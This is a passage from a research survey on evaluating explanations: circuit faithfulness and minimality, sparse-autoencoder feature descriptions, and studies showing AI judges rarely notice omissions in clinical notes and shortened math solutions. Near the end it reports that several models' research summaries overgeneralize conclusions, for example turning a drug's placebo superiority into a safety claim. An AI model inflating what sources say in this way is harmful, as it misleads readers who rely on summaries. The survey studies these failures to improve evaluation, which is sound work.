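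A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, so nobody can test every removal. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and the circuit and the model still performed similarly. They then built subsets one component at a time, choosing each component to make the difference in performance as large as possible. This search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance, so the circuit failed the strictest version of the test. Every component passed the minimality test, but some changed performance by only about 1% of the original.

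Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that work against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, so anyone looking only at faithfulness would have preferred it. But when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, the model performed much better than the simpler circuit.

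### Where the comparison with text breaks down

The comparison holds in one respect, because only parsimony rules out a full copy, whether of a model or a log. A circuit that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, just as a copy of an entire log is accurate and omits nothing.

But circuit faithfulness tests behavior, not whether statements are true. Wang and colleagues also made claims about what their heads do, for instance that certain heads copy names, but the gap of 0.46 doesn't test those claims. They checked the name-copying claim separately by calculating what each of these heads would write if it attended fully to a name. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. That check is much closer to accuracy in a text. Swapping the labels on two groups of heads in the diagram would make the descriptions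 of both false, but the circuit would score the same on all three criteria.

A report can omit needed facts without making its other sentences false, and it can contain every needed fact along with many falsehoods, so its accuracy and completeness can vary separately. Leaving a necessary head out of a circuit, however, lowers *F*(*C*) and so harms faithfulness as well as completeness. Wang and colleagues' completeness includes faithfulness as a special case, because the two formulas are identical when *K* is empty, so a circuit can't be complete in this sense without being faithful.

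Checking a report for completeness takes one comparison with someone's list of needed facts. Checking a circuit requires no such list once the researcher has chosen a task and a performance measure, but the circuit's performance must match the model's whichever of the circuit's components are removed from both.

Minimality and parsimony differ most clearly in how they treat repetition. A report that states the same fact twice contains padding, but a circuit with two copies of the same mechanism may be exactly right, because the model itself may have two copies.

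### How a search misses backups

Testing every removal is impossible, so later researchers adopted a simpler test of completeness. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the rest fails at the task. They argue that sampling subsets, as Wang and colleagues did, gives an unreliable estimate. They also measure faithfulness more directly, as the share of right answers that the circuit gives on its own.

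Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of removal test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They trace incompleteness to the way components combine, and they distinguish three cases. An AND gate works only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate works if any of them is, and an ADDER gate sums the contributions of its inputs.

In their toy model, inputs A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the model adds the two results. If each working gate contributes 1, the full output is 2. The table covers only the four inputs, and the adding step stays in place throughout.

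| Inputs in the circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without these inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is faithful because it matches the full output, but it is incomplete because A₄ keeps the OR gate working after the circuit is removed. The second circuit is complete by the removal test but unfaithful, because A₁ can't operate the AND gate without A₂. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input to the AND gate but only one to the OR gate, and the smallest complete circuit needs the reverse, so a circuit that passes both tests must have more than three inputs.

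The second circuit is complete by the removal test but not by Wang and colleagues' test, which it fails even with nothing removed, because its output is 1 and the model's is 2.

The toy model also explains why searches tend to miss backups. Most methods start with the model running normally and switch off one connection at a time. Switching off A₃ changes nothing while A₄ is on, so the search discards A₃ and then finds that A₄ is essential. If it had tested A₄ first, it would have kept A₃ instead, so two searches of the same model can return different circuits. Starting with everything off and restoring one connection at a time has the opposite weakness. Restoring A₃ or A₄ has a visible effect, but restoring A₁ alone does nothing.

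Chen and colleagues combined the two directions and tested the result on three language tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing their circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by the usual search, and their circuits varied less between runs. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful when run alone, so a researcher who tested only faithfulness would have seen no benefit. In the task with Mary and John, the inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

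A circuit can also fail in the opposite way, as Yu and colleagues found with ACDC, a typical automated search method. On the same task, the model without ACDC's circuit chose the right name 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing, so the circuit was complete by the removal test. But the circuit alone scored only 51.6%. A circuit from Yu and colleagues' own method scored 100% alone, and the model without it scored 49.2%. A circuit can pass the removal test even if it omits other steps the task needs, because damaging one step that every route passes through is enough to ruin performance.

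These figures also depend on how the missing parts are turned off. Yu and colleagues set them to zero. They argue that mean ablation is too lenient because averaged activity still resembles the original. On this task, they measured a similarity of 0.94 between the two, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.60 for activity from an unrelated sentence. Wang and colleagues had rejected zeros as arbitrary and found that they gave noisy results. A circuit's faithfulness score therefore needs to be reported with the ablation method, much as a summary's accuracy score needs to be reported with the counting unit.

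### Four meanings of minimal

Minimality also has several definitions. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give four in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, each stricter than the last. They assume a test for whether a circuit is faithful and ask how much of the circuit could be removed with the rest still passing.

Their example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component *v*₁ outputs *x*₂. Components *v*₂ and *v*₃ both output *x*₁. Components *v*₄ and *v*₅ both output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, and *v*₆ always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Because *v*₂ cancels *v*₃ and *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, the network's output always equals *x*₂. A circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the network for every input.

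- *Quasi-minimal*: removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit. The set *v*₁ to *v*₅ qualifies, because it fails without *v*₁.
- *Locally minimal*: removing any single component breaks it. The set {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} qualifies, because *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel only when both are present. Removing both at once leaves *v*₁, which is still faithful.
- *Subset-minimal*: removing any group of components breaks it. The pair {*v*₂, *v*₄} qualifies, because together they give *x*₂ and neither does so alone.
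- *Cardinally minimal*: no faithful circuit anywhere in the network is smaller. Only {*v*₁} qualifies.

For a simple report, these distinctions mostly disappear. If each statement gives one needed fact and removing any one would lose a fact, the report is already as short as possible. But a circuit's components interact in ways that separate statements usually don't, so removing components one at a time can leave a circuit much larger than the smallest one.

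All four definitions differ from Wang and colleagues', under which the circuit with two parallel sub-circuits is minimal because each component matters once its backup is removed. That circuit isn't even quasi-minimal if faithfulness is the only test, because it stays faithful when any single component is removed. A researcher who keeps shrinking a circuit while it stays faithful will therefore delete the backups that completeness requires.

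Stricter minimality also takes more computation. In a network of 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of ten faithfulness checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million. A simple search gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The six-component example does not meet this condition, since {*v*₁} is faithful and {*v*₁, *v*₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition can hold if the researcher requires the circuit to be faithful over a range of inputs and of replacement values for the ablated parts.

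That demand makes circuits somewhat larger. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, circuits that Hadad and colleagues tested only on sampled images averaged 12.6 neurons. Just 19.2% of these circuits stayed close to the network's output under every small change to the images. When the researchers required a mathematical proof of this agreement, the circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and all of them passed. Judging by size alone would therefore have favored the less reliable circuits. The proof took about ten minutes of computing per circuit, while sampling took a third of a second.

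The size of an explanation depends on what the researcher counts. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, from conciseness, which measures the length of its description. They warn that parsimony is hard to define because it isn't always clear what counts as an entity. For example, one method that Yu and colleagues tested on the Mary and John task kept less than 2% of GPT-2 small's weights but 94% of its components and every connection between them.

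In larger models, a computation may be spread across so many components that testing them one at a time reveals little. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how models with three to four billion parameters learn invented labels from examples in a prompt, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant remarks. About twenty attention heads record which kind of sentence each label followed. No single head accounts for more than 5% of this effect, but the top twenty together account for 64% to 92%. Ablating six of the heads the paper identified did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

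Gao and Gao also found about two dozen heads that work against the most recent label. Removing them nearly triples the model's average margin for the right label, but also biases the model toward the most recent one. A circuit without these heads could therefore outperform the model. Wang and colleagues' formula would treat this as a faithfulness gap, because it penalizes differences in either direction, but a count of right answers might not show it.

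### Descriptions of features

A circuit diagram is of little use unless the reader knows what its parts do. Researchers therefore also describe *features*, directions in a network's internal activity that respond to particular content. A sparse autoencoder can extract millions of features from one model, so language models write most of the descriptions, each a short phrase about a single feature.

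*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. The system runs a large body of text through the model and records where each feature is active. It then shows a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active words marked, and asks for a description. In the last step, called *detection scoring*, a judge reads the description and some new passages, and predicts which of the passages activate the feature.

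A description works like a rule for sorting texts, and two ratios measure how well it sorts them:

- *precision* = texts that match the description and activate the feature / all texts that match the description;
- *recall* = texts that match the description and activate the feature / all texts that activate the feature.

Precision is the closest measure to accuracy, because the description is wrong about every matching text that doesn't activate the feature. Recall is the closest to completeness. Detection scoring has no measure of parsimony. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for length, although they believe shorter descriptions are generally more useful.

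These two ratios are more closely linked than accuracy and completeness are in a report, because broadening a short phrase to cover more of the active texts usually makes it cover more inactive ones too.

Both ratios also concern only what activates a feature, not what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. For such features, they propose changing the feature's activity and testing whether the description fits the text the model then writes.

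### Why broad descriptions score well

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a feature in the model Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described as detecting English negative contractions that use "n't". Han and colleagues wrote test sentences and found that the feature was essentially a detector for "can't", since "won't" and "don't" did not activate it at all.

Detection scoring could miss this. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts contain "can't" and activate the feature, and another 300 contain only other negative contractions. The broad description matches all 400, so its recall is 100% but its precision is only 25%. A tester gives a judge the 100 active texts and 100 inactive ones drawn at random from the remaining 9,900. Only about three of the inactive texts will contain another negative contraction. Using the broad description, the judge wrongly predicts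 activity for those three and gets the other 197 right, for a score of 98.5%. If the tester had drawn all 100 inactive texts from the 300 with other negative contractions, the judge would have been wrong about every one of them and scored 50%.

The result therefore depends on which inactive texts the tester chooses. Paulo and colleagues say this choice needs further work. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already warned that overly broad explanations have good recall but poor precision. It also said that an earlier scoring method depended too heavily on recall and that precision was very resource-intensive to measure.

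The examples used to write a description also affect its breadth. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the passages with the strongest activity were specific but missed many weaker cases. Descriptions written from passages across the whole range of activity covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. Neither set of passages includes near misses, such as a sentence with "won't" that leaves the feature inactive.

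Han and colleagues supply these near misses. Their system proposes several descriptions, writes new texts to test each one, and revises or rejects it according to the feature's response. They scored descriptions on *predictive accuracy*, which is how well a description predicts activity on existing texts, and *generative accuracy*, which is whether new texts written from the description activate the feature. Generative accuracy is closer to a test of precision because it checks texts that the description says should activate the feature.

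| Descriptions of features in layer 23 | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, Han and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Neuronpedia | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Han and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The "can't" detector is in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B. In that layer, the two sets of descriptions had almost equal predictive accuracy, but the revised ones scored three times as high on producing text that activated the feature. That score was still only 0.28, so even descriptions that had been through several rounds of testing often failed. Each row covers only ten features, so the exact figures are uncertain. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar case. Neuronpedia linked a feature to web development, but texts written from that description did not activate it. The feature responded to the programming language Dart.

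An overbroad description is a more serious problem when someone uses it to check a decision. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a system that flags AI-written text and explains each decision by listing the features behind it. They required each description to reach a minimum score for how well a judge could use it to predict how strongly the feature activates in a set of documents. This removes many poor descriptions, but a broad one could still pass if few of the documents are near misses. Suppose the system flags a student's essay because of a feature that responds only to "can't". If the description covers negative contractions in general, the student could rewrite every "won't" and "don't" without changing the feature's activity.

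### One description for many features

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) points out that a description can also fit a feature without identifying it. McCann reanalyzed 722 features that experts had labeled by hand in two models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves as much uncertainty about which feature it is as choosing among about seven equally likely features. This is the opposite of the problem that worried Šekrst and Geld, who were concerned about explanations that identify without explaining.

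The rate may not be typical. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural nouns, verbs and pronouns, so the collection contains many closely related features. McCann still expects labels written by language models to collide at least as often, because automatic systems are shown less of each feature's activity and tend to produce short, general phrases.

Detection scoring misses the problem because it tests a description against one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of two features well, it gets a high score for both. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which compares a feature with its neighbors, the other features that are active on similar texts. The judge reads two passages, one that activates only the target feature and one that activates only a neighbor, and uses the description to decide which is more likely to activate the target. A description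 that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann has not yet tried the test with a judge.

McCann treats these collisions as a separate problem from overbroad descriptions, but the two overlap. The experts' notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features responded mainly in algebra or in scientific writing. A label that omits this context is too broad for those features, and a more precise one would separate them. Other features may be active on the same texts but sit in different layers or affect the output differently. Discrimination scoring can't separate these, because it needs passages that activate one feature and not the other. To distinguish them, a description would have to include each feature's location or effects, even if its precision and recall were already perfect.

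## Whether AI judges notice what is missing

Researchers use AI judges to score summaries, chains of thought and explanations for completeness. A judge that overlooks omissions will give incomplete accounts good scores, so researchers have begun to test whether judges notice what is missing.

### Missing lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, ran a very simple test of whether models notice what is missing. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, then gave a model both versions and asked it to list exactly what was missing. For the poems, the prompt explained that a student was reciting from memory and might have skipped some lines. They scored each list by F1, which is high only if the list contains most of the missing lines and little else.

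An ordinary file-comparison program would find the deleted lines almost perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on the code. Three of the models also looked for Harry Potter lines that the researchers had inserted into the poems and the code, and scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Scores were 56.9% lower on average for deletions than for insertions. Part of this gap may come from the choice of insertions, since a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem and a deleted line leaves no such clue.

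Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the attention mechanism of language models, which compares the current position in a text with a *key* computed for each earlier position. A deleted line has no position and therefore no key. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed how many gaps there were and where. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per answer.

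Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, explain why models miss omissions by pointing to the task rather than the network. They had models review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question, after adding wrong entries or removing correct ones. The models caught the added entries six to seven times more often than they noticed the missing ones. A reviewer can check a wrong entry by looking at it, but has to think of a missing entry before noticing its absence. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for added entries and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure was too small to rule out chance.

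### Clinical notes with one fact removed

In AbsenceBench, the model can compare the text with an intact copy. Someone checking a summary has only the source, which uses different words and contains much that the summary should leave out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges under these harder conditions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations, which AI scribes now draft from recordings. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three published audits of AI-written notes.

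The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that standard judges fall short. They also designed one of the two fixes they recommend. But they have published their prompts and the judges' verdicts on the test notes, and their own product's judge was among those that did badly.

They built the test in four steps:

1. A model lists the facts that a consultation's transcript establishes, without seeing any note. Three further model checks audit the list.
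2. The researchers use the list to correct an existing note and fill its gaps.
3. They make a flawed copy of the corrected note by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one.
4. Other models check the edit, for instance by confirming that the removed fact is really gone and that the note still reads naturally.

The second step was necessary because all 98 clinician-written notes they audited from public collections differed materially from the matching transcripts. The result was 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound version and a flawed one. The main analysis used 495 pairs. The flawed note had an omission in 293 of them and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

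Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the check. Fox and colleagues therefore sorted the 293 omissions by what remained. The fact was gone from 150 notes, survived in part in 86, and still appeared in full elsewhere in the note in 57.

### Comparing two notes and flagging one

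The researchers varied three features of the judge, which gave eight designs:

- *what it checks*: accuracy alone, or accuracy and completeness;
- *how it answers*: yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10;
- *how often it answers*: once, or eight times with the results averaged.

All eight judges ran on the same GPT model, with no extended reasoning. Fox and colleagues measured their performance in two ways. One is *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower than the sound version, plus half the share of ties. When the scored judge that checks both criteria answered once, it scored the note with an omission lower in 27% of pairs and the same in 63%. Its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585, where random guessing would give 0.5.

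An overseer never has a sound version of the same note to compare against. So the two rates that matter in practice are how often a judge, shown a single note, flags one that has an omission and how often it flags a sound one.

| Judge design | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Sound notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
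| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When judging single notes, even the design that compared pairs best flagged notes with omissions barely more often than sound notes.

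### More flags without better separation

Asking the yes/no judge about completeness raised its flag rate from 9.6% to 40.3% for notes with omissions, but also from 8.9% to 31.8% for sound notes. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no brought both rates back down. These changes affected how often the judge flagged notes in general, but didn't make it much better at telling which ones had an omission.

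A measure called AUC separates these two effects. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed note gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, so it doesn't depend on how low a score must be to trigger a flag. For omissions, AUC was between 0.503 and 0.575 in all eight designs.

Fox and colleagues confirmed this on clinical texts in which physicians had labeled the errors. None of the errors was an omission, yet adding a question about completeness raised the share of flawed texts that the judge flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%. It also raised the share of sound texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUC was about 0.8 with or without the question.

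Having the judge answer eight times helped mainly by breaking ties. Rewording the prompt did little, with one partial exception. Composo's own judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting it didn't help, but explicitly asking the judge to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% with the original wording to 25.6%, and left false alarms at 12.1%. Paired discrimination was still only 0.556. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, produced apparent improvements that disappeared on notes it had not used.

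In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with answers to patients' medical questions. Their judges decided whether an answer left out something a patient needed for a safe decision, and AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. On one dataset, giving GPT-5 Mini worked examples and telling it to search for omissions raised the share of incomplete answers it caught from 68% to 84% but lowered its AUC from 0.66 to 0.62. The researchers describe AUC as flat throughout, although for Llama 3.3 on the simplest scale it rose from 0.53 to 0.63. With any of these judges, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

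### Listing the facts and checking each one

An omission may be hard for a judge to notice because it leaves nothing in the account to examine. One solution is for the judge to list the facts in the source first and then check the account against that list, as in key-fact scoring. The judge then answers specific questions, such as "Does this note record the allergy to clindamycin?", instead of the general question "Is anything missing?"

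Fox and colleagues tested two versions, one of which was their own *pipeline* of separate calls to a model. One call extracts the facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest, which leaves about 38. The pipeline then looks for each fact in the note, rechecks any that seem absent, and flags the note if a fact graded critical is missing. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of sound notes.

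The other version is a single prompt that GEPA wrote during the search for better wording, with instructions to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. Under the original settings, the judge had no room to do this, and it flagged 23.0% of notes with an omission and 21.9% of sound ones. With the same prompt and a large reasoning budget, it flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of sound ones. The researchers ran the prompt three times per note and flagged a note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10.

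| Method | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Sound notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9 | 6.2 |
| RAGAS-style recipe | 0.712 | 0.809 | 99.0 | 98.7 |

The single prompt finds more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, 4.6 cents per note instead of 45. However, it returns only a number, so a doctor who gets a flag has to reread the whole note against the transcript, while the pipeline names the missing fact. Both methods miss most notes with an omission. They do better on critical facts, with detection rates of 58.9% for the single prompt and 39.7% for the pipeline.

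Giving a judge a list of facts is only part of the solution. On a subset of the notes, giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. Checking each fact separately raised it to 0.786. How the verdicts are combined also matters. If the pipeline's verdicts are averaged, one missing fact out of 38 lowers the score by less than three points. Sound notes averaged 95.3%, compared with 92.9% for notes with omissions. On the same subset, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

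The method in the last row of the table was better at detecting omissions than added or altered facts, the reverse of the usual pattern. It is a deliberately simple recipe that the researchers wrote in the style of RAGAS, a widely used open-source evaluation library. It extracts about 62 facts from the transcript and checks each against the note. No real note contains all of them, so the method flagged almost every note, including sound ones. With a recalibrated cutoff, it caught 20.9% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 10.0%.

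The pipeline checks only whether the needed facts are present, so it is also weak at detecting false content, a weakness the single prompt did not have. Anyone who uses the pipeline needs a separate judge for accuracy.

One objection to the pipeline's results is that the pipeline lists the transcript's facts and checks each one, and the researchers built the test in much the same way, using the same model to extract the facts. The RAGAS-style recipe's results partly answer this objection, since it separated the pairs about as well with different prompts and a different model for extraction. The researchers also picked ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. A physician who was one of the authors, but didn't know which method had produced which judgment, agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

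A better test used 261 notes written by three commercial AI scribes. An earlier study had verified an omission in 87 of them, and the other 174 had no known error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no known error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the earlier study had missed. Even so, neither cutoff worked as it had on the constructed notes. With a new cutoff, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those with no known error. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it named a fact that matched the verified one, according to a rough comparison of wording.

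The method also needs a good source for its list. When DeLucia and colleagues had models write a checklist for each patient's question and score the answers against it, AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. A patient's question, unlike a transcript, doesn't contain the facts that belong in the answer, so the model had to supply them from its own knowledge and two similar examples. However, *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) reports that rubrics written for each question helped a judge tell good medical answers from nearly identical flawed ones, although the judge still preferred the good answer less than 40% of the time.

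### Other models and more reasoning

The near-chance results on single notes apply to one family of models. When Fox and colleagues gave two of the eight prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, paired discrimination was still far better for added or altered facts (0.95 and 0.96) than for omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But the scored judge now flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of sound ones. Flagging every note scored below 10 raised those rates to 44.9% and 9.6%. With that threshold, a plain prompt that didn't tell the judge to list anything detected more omissions than either repair, but also raised more false alarms. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so the improvement could come from the model or from the reasoning.

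On the subset, a large reasoning budget raised the GPT judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, about halfway to the pipeline's 0.786. It made almost no difference with a more elaborate, hand-written prompt. The large budget also improved the detection of added and altered facts, so the gap between those errors and omissions didn't close.

Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 was much better at judging whether an item belonged in a set than at listing the whole set. Reasoning almost eliminated this difference for sets defined by a short rule, such as all the words in a list that contain a double letter. It did not improve GPT-5.1's tests for computer programs, where the model had to work out the requirements from a description and examples. Deciding what belongs in a clinical note is closer to the programming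 task, because no short rule settles it.

### Facts that survive elsewhere

Neither more reasoning nor the two repairs helped with the 57 notes that still stated the removed fact somewhere else. In one example, the researchers deleted a finding from the examination section, but the doctor's assessment further down still referred to it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes. The single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

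Whether these notes are incomplete is debatable. If a fact counts as included wherever it appears, the judges were right not to flag them. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such notes in the full set, so a doctor who turned to the examination section would not find it. They suggest scoring each section separately, which would test whether facts are in the right place. A list of needed facts doesn't test this unless it also gives the section where each fact belongs.

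### Reasoning with deleted steps

Mittal and Arike ran a similar test on chains of thought. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human graders had approved every step, deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps, and asked three judges to rate each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. A typical solution has 13 steps, eight of which count as the middle, so the largest deletion removes six and leaves seven. Even then, the average rating from all three judges stayed near 3.

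The same judges were much better at noticing a false step. When the researchers replaced a step with one that didn't follow from the previous steps, the judges rejected it 82.7% to 94.7% of the time. They also rejected 10.4% to 29.6% of the original, correct steps. These rates aren't directly comparable with a rating out of 4, but they show that the judges could follow the mathematics.

The generous ratings are partly understandable, because the judges saw only the shortened solution and a reader who knows some algebra can often fill in a missing line. Mittal and Arike took their reference scores from GPT-4.1, which saw the original solution and the deleted steps. The study therefore compares the judges with a better-informed model, not with human graders, and GPT-4.1 was also one of the three judges. The judges' ratings also agreed only weakly with the reference scores about which solutions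 were more complete. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the highest rank correlation was 0.33. All three judges are 2025 models, and the Gemini results on clinical notes are a reason to expect newer models to do better.

### Agreement on what matters

A judge that notices a missing fact still has to decide whether it matters. Fox and colleagues had two generations of the same model family grade the importance of facts, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models from different families reached 0.662 with a written rubric. The second comparison used different models and many more facts, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement.

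A physician author graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, and matched those grades on 14 facts and was one grade away on the other six. The pipeline's own importance grades did worse. The same physician regraded ten facts that had caused the pipeline to flag a note, and at first considered only one critical. After looking at the context, the physician considered six critical and all ten clinically material.

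AI judges and doctors can also agree that an answer is incomplete but give different reasons. A study that counted only verdicts would record this as a success for the judge. DeLucia and colleagues found that when both called an answer incomplete, their explanations matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted one about conditions such as preeclampsia.

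In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) train a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record doctors would include in their own summaries. For a new patient, this model, rather than a judge, picks the 100 sentences that seem most important. The judge checks only whether the AI-written summary covers each one. The uncovered sentences are the suspected omissions.

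Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. With a method that learned from doctors' past choices, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 real omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 when a language model rated the importance of every sentence. When both clinicians had to agree, the averages were 2.84 and 0.68. Learning from doctors' choices therefore seems to identify what matters better than asking a model, though it would also repeat doctors' habitual omissions.

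Both clinicians confirmed only about half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed. They agreed more on whether a summary contained a sentence's content (kappa 0.647), so importance may be harder for people to judge too. The study didn't measure how many omissions the method missed. It also didn't test the clinicians on sentences that were already covered or plainly unimportant, so it's unclear how readily they said yes.

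### Human reviewers

The limited evidence suggests that doctors miss omissions and factual errors about equally often, although omissions should be harder to notice if a reviewer has to think of the missing item first. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Fox and colleagues describe the detection rate as roughly the same for omissions and factual errors, at between a quarter and a third.

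Four flawed drafts are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of error. The physicians were also editing short messages, not checking notes against a transcript. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they collected published figures from other studies. In one, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, an easier task because the sentence often shows that a word is missing.

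## Overgeneralization and padding

Two common defects don't fit neatly under any one of the three questions. An *overgeneralization* is a claim that is wider or more certain than its target supports, so a grader can treat it as a false statement or as a true one with a missing qualifier. *Padding* is true content that is repeated or irrelevant. It should lower only parsimony, but some judges reward it and some metrics count harmless additions as inaccuracies.

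### Exaggerated research summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They coded each text by the form of its conclusions. A text had a *generalized* conclusion if it contained at least one of these:

- *generic*: a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
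- *present tense*: a result stated as true now, not as something that happened in a particular sample;
- *action-guiding*: a recommendation, where a restricted conclusion would only describe a result.

In one case, the original text concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young patients. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo and the time limit, and added a safety claim that the quoted conclusion did not make.

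For 100 clinical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the articles, and 4.85 times as high as in the expert summaries. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

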